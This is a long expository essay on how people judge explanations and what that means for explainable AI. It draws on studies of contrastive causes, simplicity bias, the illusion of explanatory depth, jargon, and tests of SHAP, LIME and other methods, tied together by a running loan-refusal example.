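To explain why E happened rather than F, David Lewis, another philosopher, proposed citing a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F. His example was his own visit to Monash University in 1979. Monash's invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to see friends doesn't explain it, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, Monash's invitation would still meet Lewis's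 condition but would no longer explain the choice.

Lipton's own answer is that the cause must have made a difference, which usually means that it was present in the case of E and nothing corresponding to it was present in the case of F. The Monash invitation explains the visit only if Oxford sent none. Ruth can use this to test the bank's reason for refusing her loan. If a colleague who also started eight months ago got a loan, her time in the job cannot by itself explain why the bank refused her and not him.

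Lipton admits that the account is incomplete. Two real cases usually differ in several ways, and the account does not determine which differences count. It is also harder to apply when there is no second case to compare, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell.

Contrastive explanations are useful as well as natural. Lipton imagines a car that gives off black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many causes that the engine needs to run, and a driver who removed one of those might stop the car from starting. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally identifies the fault. Besch and Gerstenberg cite recent work in which contrastive explanations improved people's own decision-making.

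### One cause out of many

Even with a clear foil, there are usually several causes to choose from. When lightning strikes dry leaves and starts a fire, both the lightning and the dry leaves are necessary, but people tend to say that the lightning caused the fire. Lewis declined to theorise about such choices, which he put down to "principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward replies in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that experiments have since shown these choices to be quite systematic.

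When an outcome depends on two causes, people generally see the abnormal one, meaning the one that is rarer or that breaks a rule, as more of a cause. In a scenario that Woodward describes, a secretary keeps pens on a desk that staff may take but faculty members may not. A staff member and a faculty member each take a pen, and the secretary has nothing to write with when an important message comes in. People rate the faculty member as more of a cause than the staff member, although the problem would not have happened if either had left their pen.

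The pattern reverses when either cause alone would have been enough. Suppose a light comes on when anyone enters a room, and two people walk in together, one who comes every day and one who rarely does. People should tend to name the regular visitor as the cause.

Woodward considers several purposes these habits might serve. Selecting a cause may show people where to intervene, as when a department decides to enforce its rule about pens. It may balance how necessary a cause was against how close it came to being sufficient. People may also favour causes that would have produced the effect under many circumstances. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, similarly proposes that selection trades off abstraction against stability.

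None of these purposes fits people's choices perfectly. Woodward notes that people sometimes select causes that aren't the best place to intervene. The fire seems to be such a case, since nobody can stop lightning but somebody could clear the leaves.

Feature attributions don't select causes in this way. LIME, for example, computes its weights without regard to whether an entry is unusual or improper. A reader who thinks lenders should not use postcodes may well pick the postcode as the cause of a loan refusal even when its weight is small.

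### An answer to somebody

Explanations are also part of a conversation. Hilton (1991) argues that researchers should study the question and the answer together, because the same wording can imply different contrasts. Someone who asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan might mean why it bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951. A suitable answer would then be that in 1945 the Americans had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies.

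Hilton adds that explanations have to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, so they should be informative, relevant, clear and likely to be true. This is another reason to leave some causes out. Oxygen helps to cause a forest fire, but mentioning it would tell most listeners nothing new.

The maxims also make omissions risky, because a listener who expects the speaker to be informative will assume that the cause named mattered most. If a message mentions only Ruth's eight months in the job, she could reasonably conclude that her postcode hardly mattered.

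People seldom state the foil, so the listener has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners do this, using 200 people and 15 short scenes. In some scenes, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose which foil somebody had in mind when asking "Why did Sally open the window?", such as why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what was likely to happen next. People seem to ask themselves what would look surprising once the event is known.

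Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B matched people's most common choice of foil in 12 of the 15 scenes, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in six and five. The models had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to reason, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a model that misunderstands a question can give a true explanation that doesn't help the person who asked. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions.

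### One disease or two

Psychologists have also studied how people choose between two explanations that both fit the facts. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested whether people prefer the explanation with fewer causes. The study used invented diseases so that participants couldn't draw on medical knowledge.

An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When people had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation.

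This is a sensible choice if all three diseases are equally rare. Suppose each affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, and that having one disease doesn't make another more likely. Then:

- probability of Tritchet's syndrome = 50/750 = 0.067
- probability of both other diseases = 50/750 × 50/750 = 0.0044

One disease is 15 times as likely as two. But if 250 of the 750 aliens have Morad's disease and 220 have a Humel infection, the probability of having both rises to 250/750 × 220/750 = 0.098, which makes two diseases more likely than one.

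In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 people how many aliens had each disease. There were eight sets of numbers, and 18 people saw each set. The table gives five of the sets. The fourth column shows how many people would have chosen the single disease if their choices had matched the probabilities.

| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens with each of the other two | Aliens expected to have both of those | Would choose the single disease if matching the probabilities | Chose the single disease |
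|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 and 50 | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 50 | 195 and 214 | 56 | 47% | 89% |
| 50 | 250 and 220 | 73 | 41% | 61% |
| 50 | 268 and 280 | 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 610 and 620 | 504 | 9% | 39% |

People did respond to the numbers. Lombrozo's analysis suggests that, as a group, they gave the numbers roughly the right weight but began with a bias, as if the single disease were about four times as likely as the pair. In the fourth row, the odds are 1 to 2 against the single disease. Multiplying them by the initial bias of 4 to 1 gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour, or 67%. The estimate treats the share of people who chose an explanation as the group's degree of belief. It does not measure what any one person believed, since someone who calculated perfectly would always choose the likelier explanation.

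The preference for simple explanations also affected people's memory. In a third experiment, 108 people watched aliens take tests for each disease instead of reading totals. Those who chose the single disease, even though the pair was twice as likely, later estimated that 19% of the population had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was just under 7%. Lombrozo concludes that committing to the simple explanation probably distorted people's estimates, since they overestimated only that disease, and only when it was the less likely explanation.

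When Lombrozo did the multiplication for people, most of the preference disappeared. With the numbers from the third row, 61% had chosen the single disease, but only 17% chose it once they read that about 73 aliens had both of the others. People seem to use simplicity in place of a probability they don't have or haven't worked out. This works well when causes are rare and nothing else is known, but it misleads people who have the relevant evidence and haven't combined it.

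### When people want more causes

Other studies have found that people sometimes prefer complex explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* cites Zemla and colleagues (2017) as an example. *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning* (Stephan, 2023) also cites Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) as qualifying the finding that people prefer simple explanations.

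The first of these papers, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, reports an experiment with 544 adults. Their preference for simplicity was strongest when the explanations covered two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was only modest when the explanations covered a single effect, produced by either one cause or two acting together. With a third causal structure, people preferred the more complex explanation.

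*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) gives a reason why a complex explanation can be the right choice. A simple explanation is usually more probable before anyone looks at the data, but it often fits the data less well. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease that causes a fever in 20% of cases, while 3% have a pair of diseases that together cause a fever in 90% of cases. If a patient has a fever, the pair is the more likely explanation, because 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 is greater than 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020. In Lombrozo's study, the diseases always caused their symptoms, so both explanations fitted perfectly and the complex one had no such advantage.

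For the same reason, Lombrozo's experiments are weak support for using short lists of features. Both explanations of Treda's illness covered every symptom, but a list cut from ten features to three usually accounts for less of what the model did, so a reader may have good reason to want the longer list.

### Effects that nobody has checked

Philosophers of science generally favour a hypothesis that explains more of the evidence, and lay people tend to agree. If Cheryl is tired, has gained weight and feels sick, people prefer pregnancy as an explanation, which accounts for all three symptoms, to a stomach virus, which accounts only for the nausea.

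Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, asked what happens when some of the predicted effects are unknown. They call the number of such effects an explanation's latent scope. In one of their problems, the narrow spell causes lumps and spots, and the broad spell causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

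P(broad | lumps) ÷ P(narrow | lumps) = [P(broad) ÷ P(narrow)] × [P(lumps | broad) ÷ P(lumps | narrow)]

If the spells are equally common and both always cause lumps, each bracket equals 1 and the two spells are equally likely. But when 30 people typed the explanation they found most satisfying for problems like this, 72% of their answers named the narrow spell and 7% named the broad one. In another version, participants read that the spells were equally common and always had their effects. Those who then had to choose between the two picked the narrow spell 80% of the time.

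Stephan doubts that this is a robust error. In six experiments with 2,200 people, the preference was much weaker when participants could answer that both explanations were equally likely, and only a minority seemed to be reasoning badly. Some of the others may have made a fair inference. If bumps would be easy to see and nobody mentions any, Daryl probably has none.

Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) replied in *The latent scope bias* with two new studies in which people again answered in their own words, so nobody had to choose between two wrong answers. Asked for the most satisfying explanation, people gave the narrow one in 55% of answers and the broad one in 8%. Asked for the most likely explanation, they gave the narrow one in 62% and the broad one in 6%. The remaining answers were noncommittal. The researchers also reviewed earlier work and concluded that most of 44 studies showed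 the preference for narrow explanations.

The forced choice therefore cannot be the only cause of the preference, but Stephan's point about missing evidence still has some merit. Participants in the new studies were not told why some symptoms were unconfirmed. In one of Stephan's studies, the preference was statistically significant when participants were given no reason for the missing laboratory results, but not when they were told that someone had spilled coffee on them.

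When a preference for explanations without unchecked predictions is a bias, it could lead people who check AI systems to miss mistakes. Suppose an engineer finds that a bank's model has misjudged one applicant. The model may mishandle that applicant's unusual job, or it may mishandle everybody from the same district. The second explanation predicts further mistakes that nobody has looked for yet, and an engineer who finds it less satisfying for that reason may never look for them.

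### Giving it a name

In a play by Molière, a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and the examiners applaud. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether people find such answers satisfying.

In one story used in the experiments, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Some participants read that Randy did it because he has "Depathapy", a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read the same explanation without the name. The researchers had invented the word, so it added no medical information, yet people found the explanation more satisfying with the name. A third experiment supported the idea that a name leads people to infer an underlying cause for the behaviour.

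This inference is often reasonable, because doctors tend to name a condition when they suspect that its symptoms have something in common. A name can therefore be evidence that somebody has found a cause. But people also seem to respond to how familiar a name is. In experiments with 1,054 people, Hemmatian (2020) found that diagnostic labels seemed more explanatory when they were in common use, even though the explanations were circular.

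A bank could easily take advantage of this by telling Ruth that it turned her down because she is a "Tier 3 applicant", when the phrase means only that her score was below 0.65. She might feel that she had received a reason, but she would know nothing more about the model.

### Miller's review

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, introduced much of this research to people who build AI systems. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller compared this to "the inmates running the asylum", because the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what is useful to lay users.

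Miller draws four main lessons from the literature. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and biases affect which causes are selected. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Explanations are also social, so a good explainer takes into account what the listener already believes.

In the third lesson, Miller argues that quoting a statistic is a poor way to explain something. If the bank told Ruth that many people with forms like hers fail to repay, she would still want to know why they fail. Miller sums up the lesson as "probabilities probably don't matter", but agrees that likelihood is important, and Lombrozo's participants clearly did use probabilities to choose between explanations.

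The main objection to using these lessons as a design guide is that people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them. Ruth's original message is false, but it follows all four. It addresses why the bank refused her rather than lending to her, names a single cause, quotes no statistics and fits what she probably believes about lenders. Miller says that truth matters and would not recommend such a message, but a designer could follow all four lessons without noticing that the message was false. Asking readers how satisfied they were would not reveal the problem either. *Motivated to learn*, a set of five studies, links satisfaction with an explanation to how much useful learning people think they have gained, and they can be wrong about that.

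The objection applies to faithful explanations too. If the bank asked applicants to choose between the counterfactual about Ruth's debts and the one about her postcode, they might well choose the one about debts, because it sounds normal and gives them something to do. Ruth would then never see the one about her postcode, which gave her grounds for a complaint.

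## When does an explanation produce understanding, and when only the feeling of it?

People often learn more by explaining a topic to themselves, which psychologists call self-explaining, than by other methods such as reading the text twice. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies for this finding, including one by Chi and colleagues from 1994.

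Explaining seems to help partly because it prompts people to look for a general rule. Williams and Lombrozo (2010) asked some participants to explain why an item might belong to a category and others to describe the item carefully. Those who explained were more likely to discover the subtle rule that decided membership. The comparison is fair because describing an item also requires studying it closely. Meyers and colleagues attribute the benefit to explainers' motivation to find the structure that different cases share.

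This only helps if the cases share a structure and the person has seen enough of them. Otherwise the person may settle on a neat rule that is wrong. Users of AI run this risk all the time, because most explanations cover one decision and leave the user to work out how the model behaves in general. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, point out that experiments on explainable AI tacitly put the burden of self-explaining on the participants. A loan officer has the same burden when they read twenty attribution lists and conclude that certain postcodes always count against an applicant. The officer may feel that they understand the model, but they can't tell from the lists whether their conclusion is right.

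### Zippers and can openers

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday things, using a procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. After that, they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

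*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped strongly each time they re-rated it during the study, and that many were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta, so it isn't just a general tendency to boast.

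Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes. People may mistake information they can see in an object for knowledge they have in memory. They may understand one level of a system and assume that they understand the levels below it, as when someone who knows what brakes do assumes they also know how the brake lines work. An explanation also has no obvious end point, whereas someone asked for a capital city knows they have finished once they name it. And people rarely have to produce explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from.

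In everyday speech, asking how something works can mean asking how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry sound. People who know how to use a device may therefore rate their understanding highly without having thought about its mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also think they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as such sources become more convenient.

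Meyers and colleagues found that the usual account of why ratings fall, that people discover specific gaps when they try to explain, can't be complete. In their first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained, but also for others. Across the series of experiments, people who had tried to explain a zipper even reported knowing less about how snow forms, although thinking about zippers wouldn't reveal a gap in their knowledge of snow.

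Such ratings tend to fall anyway when people repeat them, so the second and third experiments included people who had explained nothing, and the effect remained. A failed explanation therefore seems to lower people's confidence in general, as well as about the topic. This means that when researchers evaluate AI explanations, a fall in a user's rating is a sign of overconfidence but a poor guide to what the user has misunderstood.

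### Is the feeling any use?

Ylikoski, like Speith and colleagues, treats understanding as an ability. The sense of understanding is a feeling that usually comes with this ability, but a person can have either without the other.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is highly unreliable because it often comes from overconfidence, and concluded that philosophers of science should give up the notion of understanding. Ylikoski replies that Trout cited no studies of how people explain things and relied on a general bias towards overconfidence, which other researchers have questioned on theoretical and methodological grounds. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments are better evidence that the feeling is unreliable, since they don't depend on that general bias. But they don't support giving up the notion of understanding, because the experimenters could only show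 that people's ratings of their understanding were too high by comparing them with what people could explain.

Drawing on Keil's later work, Ylikoski also says that the feeling of understanding gives people the confidence to try things and signals when they can stop looking for more information. This signal is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because completely understanding anything would take far too long. The pleasure of satisfying curiosity also motivates people to learn.

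The feeling can therefore start an inquiry and keep it going, but it is a much less safe reason to end one. A loan officer who feels they understand the bank's model after three explanations will probably not read a fourth, and will miss whatever the first three did not cover. Ylikoski thinks scientists are especially exposed to this problem because they have no expert answer to compare their explanations with. The loan officer is in a better position because they can write down what they expect the model to do with the next form, then run the model on it.

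### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists can also create the feeling on purpose by giving people explanations that contain no information. One example is the invented condition "Depathapy", which made an explanation of Randy's theft more satisfying. Other researchers have added scientific terms to weak or circular explanations and found that readers liked them better, in neuroscience, mathematics and other natural sciences. The extra length does not fully account for the effect. Yet research on science communication has found that jargon makes explanations harder to understand.

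Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), tried to reconcile these findings in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One of their questions was why some candies give off sparks when crushed. The circular answer was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A second version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. In a third, the jargon replaced some of the plain words. They made the same three versions of minimal explanations and of complete ones, which gave each step from cause to effect. The table shows how much the jargon changed people's ratings, in points.

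| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon as replacement | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it made them no easier to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. People reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for at least part of the extra satisfaction. The terms did not have to mean anything, since the effect remained when the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with the invented word "dryholysis" in one experiment.

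Jargon also made readers rate the source as more expert, but that alone can't explain the pattern. Jargon raised those ratings for complete explanations too, yet it did not make complete explanations more satisfying.

Trying to explain something themselves makes people less susceptible to jargon. In another of the experiments, 512 people rated two circular explanations, tried to write their own, and then rated the originals again. Satisfaction ratings fell by 0.42 for explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without. A follow-up question that people could answer only if they had read a complete explanation also reduced the appeal of jargon. Ylikoski wrote in 2009 that nobody had studied how to make the sense of understanding more reliable. These results suggest that making people use an explanation before they judge it makes that sense more reliable.

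### Sixteen loan requests

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to explanations of AI. Participants acted as private lenders on a lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment.

The researchers explained each estimate with SHAP, a feature attribution method that borrows an idea from game theory. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game and shares out among them the difference between the model's usual prediction and the one it made for this borrower:

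predicted risk = 32% + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*₇

Here 32% is the share of borrowers in the data who missed a payment, and each *φ* is the contribution of one of the model's seven features. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. The table used red for contributions that raised the risk and blue for those that lowered it, and left out any smaller than one percentage point. Participants could also call up new requests or enter an imaginary borrower and see the model's prediction.

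Features may interact, so the same number of dependents could matter a great deal for one borrower and hardly at all for another. A single number per feature hides this, yet the explanation can look complete because the contributions add up exactly. Chromik and colleagues suspected that people who knew which features the model used, and had seen their effects on a few borrowers, would wrongly assume they knew how the model worked for everybody.

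In the online study, 107 people first looked at the predictions without explanations. They then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions, and saw how they had done. Another 40 people skipped the first stage and did the rest over a video call with a moderator. Everyone rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features.

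| After this stage | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing their own account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, people answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly online and 2.85 with a moderator. Guessing would have averaged 1.86. The participants had therefore learned something, but only enough to answer about one more question correctly. Yet they rated themselves above the level of knowing which features mattered most, and online participants had done so even before they saw any explanation.

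Writing an account of the model lowered ratings significantly only in the group with a moderator. Participants in that group spent 10.9 minutes on the account, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group, and people who put little effort into an explanation may not notice its gaps. Answering the prediction questions did not lower ratings in either group, so people seem not to have realized how badly they were doing until they saw their results.

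The final drop in ratings is the largest one online, but also the hardest to interpret. People who have just learned they got three out of eight questions right have an obvious reason to lower their rating, whether or not they have found a gap in their understanding. The study also had no group that took the test without seeing explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to the scores. The gap between ratings and performance is the more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on why the ratings fell.

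Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems with the data or the model. They also cite a study by Collaris and colleagues in which users did not question the validity of local explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.

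### Reading more than is there

This is all fairly early work, but a recent study supports it and gives a clearer idea of how people go wrong. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at a model's score for one applicant with three kinds of explanation: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed the same.

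For each kind of explanation, Xuan and colleagues asked people which features had the biggest impact, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if that value rose, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions. People generally read the information in an explanation correctly. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption that let them work one out.

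Seven of the nine, for example, took the features in the counterfactual to be the most important ones. Ruth might make the same mistake if the bank told her only that she would have got the loan with £2,000 of debts. She might conclude that her debts were the main problem, when her postcode counted against her more. Four of the nine also treated an attribution as advice. One of them reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and the applicant should raise them. But an attribution describes the effect of a feature's current value, not what would happen if that value changed.

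All nine assumed that the curves for one applicant would hold for other applicants too. They were looking for a general rule, which helped people in Williams and Lombrozo's experiment, but here they drew it from a single case.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because readers need to know how the method works to see what they can't infer from it. More information did not reliably correct the misreadings. When participants saw all three explanations together, the answers to all four questions were on the screen, but many still relied on the explanation they found most intuitive. They used the others to confirm what they already thought, or ignored them when they didn't fit. A chatbot that responded to questions with further explanations did not reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first inference.

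A larger study tested two chatbots with 316 people. Each person saw an explanation, either attributions or curves, with a short note about what it showed. A third of them got nothing else. Another third could also question a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. The remaining third had a chatbot that did this and also gave them an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people recognised this.

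| Condition | Attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits and gave a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People given only the short note correctly answered 67.6% of the attribution questions whose answers they could read directly. A test with only such questions would have made their understanding look quite good.

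Scores also rose on the questions that did have an answer, to 80.4% for people who saw attributions and used the full chatbot. If the chatbots had only taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, those scores would have fallen. The people who had both attributions and the full chatbot still missed about a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer.

People's opinions of the explanations barely reflected how well they understood them. People in the three conditions did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, although some were more than twice as good as others at recognising what the explanations left out. Among those who saw attributions, people whose chatbot only pointed out limits understood the explanation better than people who had no chatbot, but rated the same explanation as less detailed.

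## How can a study test whether a person understands a model?

People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to what they can do, so researchers also give them tasks with right answers. Suppose the bank's loan officers have spent a morning studying explanations of its model. A researcher could then test them in at least five ways, each requiring a different ability.

### Five tests at the bank

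In forward simulation, a loan officer reads a new applicant's form and predicts whether the model will approve the loan. The researcher should withhold the explanation for that form, because some explanations give the answer away. Scoring is easy, since the researcher only has to run the model. The test measures how well the officer can predict the model's decisions, but not whether the officer knows the reasons for them. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes knowing how to do or decide something from knowing that something is the case, and forward simulation is mainly evidence of knowing how.

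In counterfactual simulation, the officer sees Ruth's form, the refusal and the explanation, and predicts what the model would do if one entry were different. The bank's engineers found that ten years in her job would not have changed the refusal, but another postcode would have. An officer who believed the bank's message about her eight months in the job would probably get both predictions wrong, so this test can expose a plausible but unfaithful explanation. It measures whether the officer knows how an entry affects the decision, which is what Ruth needs from anyone advising her. But an officer could predict the effect of any change to Ruth's form and still be unable to predict the decision on the next applicant.

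To test whether officers can spot the model's errors, the researcher shows them its decisions about past borrowers, asks which ones were wrong, and checks their answers against the bank's repayment records. This measures how well officers assess decisions, which matters most when they are allowed to overrule the model. However, an experienced officer may catch a bad decision without knowing anything about the model.

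A researcher can also plant a flaw in a model and ask people what is wrong with it. For example, the researcher could train a model on loan records altered so that everyone who typed their postcode in lower case repaid their loan. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an automatic version for text. Researchers insert known shortcut words into the data, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether an explanation method ranks those words near the top. Giving the same explanations to people would test whether they can debug a model. The researcher must still verify that the model relies on the flaw, because otherwise people who fail to report it may be right. The test doesn't measure whether people understand anything else about the model, and people who know that they are looking for a flaw will probably search harder than an engineer who suspects nothing.

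Finally, the researcher can ask officers to state the model's rule in words. This tests whether they can explain the rule, but it underrates people who know it but cannot express it. It also works only when the rule is short enough to write down, and few real models have a rule that short. A prediction test cannot replace this one, because some people who predicted the AI well in the experiment by Baer and colleagues described the wrong pattern.

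### How much did the explanation add?

A high score does not show that an explanation helped, because the officers may have known the answers already. Simulatability gain is the difference that the explanation makes:

simulatability gain = accuracy at predicting the model with explanations − accuracy without them

Suppose the officers predict the model's decisions on 32 forms. They get 20 right on average (62.5%) before seeing any explanations and 24 right (75%) afterwards, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Colin and colleagues' measure of usefulness divides the second accuracy by the first, which gives 1.2. A misleading explanation can make the gain negative. The starting score also limits the gain, because officers who begin at 95% cannot gain more than five points.

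The choice of forms can also distort the result. Suppose the model is right about 85% of applicants. An officer who always knows who deserves a loan could predict 85% of its decisions by answering with their own judgment, without knowing anything about the model. If the researcher chooses the forms so that the model is right about half of them, the same officer scores 50%, the same as guessing.

### Five methods before and after

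Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this kind of balancing in an experiment on five explanation methods. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted the outputs of a model that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Others predicted the outputs of a model that used a table of personal details to decide whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year.

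For forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. For counterfactual simulation, they saw cases with the model's outputs and predicted its output for an altered version of each, first without explanations and then with them.

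The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points. The columns for films and incomes combine both kinds of test, and the last two columns combine both kinds of data.

| Method | What people saw | Films | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five features | +1.0 | +11.3 (significant) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly guarantees the output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
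| Prototype | The most similar known case, and the features that mattered to the match | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 (significant) |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that reverses the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Only LIME on the income data and Prototype in counterfactual simulation clearly helped. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their confidence intervals are so wide; the 95% interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. Even if no method had any effect, 20 comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance. No group studied the examples twice without explanations, so part of any gain may come from seeing them a second time. The experiment is stronger evidence that none of the five methods helped a great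 deal in all the tests than that any one of them is useless.

One of the test items shows how a true explanation can fail. The model had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A program then changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the model switched to negative. Even with explanations, only seven of 13 answers were right. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive label likely, which didn't help once the word was gone. People needed to know which words the positive label depended on, but the rule only identified one that was enough to make that label likely.

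The before-and-after design is still in use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to the explanations that language models give of their own behavior. Some researchers now also use language models to make the predictions, although *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict without using the explanation.

### Easier to predict, no easier to correct

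An explanation that helps people predict a model's output may not help them catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) reached this conclusion in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, after four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the resulting price. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same details. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so that only the presentation of the model differed between groups. In the first experiment, participants guessed the price the model would predict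 for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices best, but making the formula visible was not enough by itself, because people who saw all eight features predicted them worse than the other groups did. When people estimated the prices of ordinary apartments themselves, those who saw the two-feature formula stayed no closer to the model's prices than those whose eight-feature formula was hidden. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

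The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula had the best chance of noticing this, but they corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

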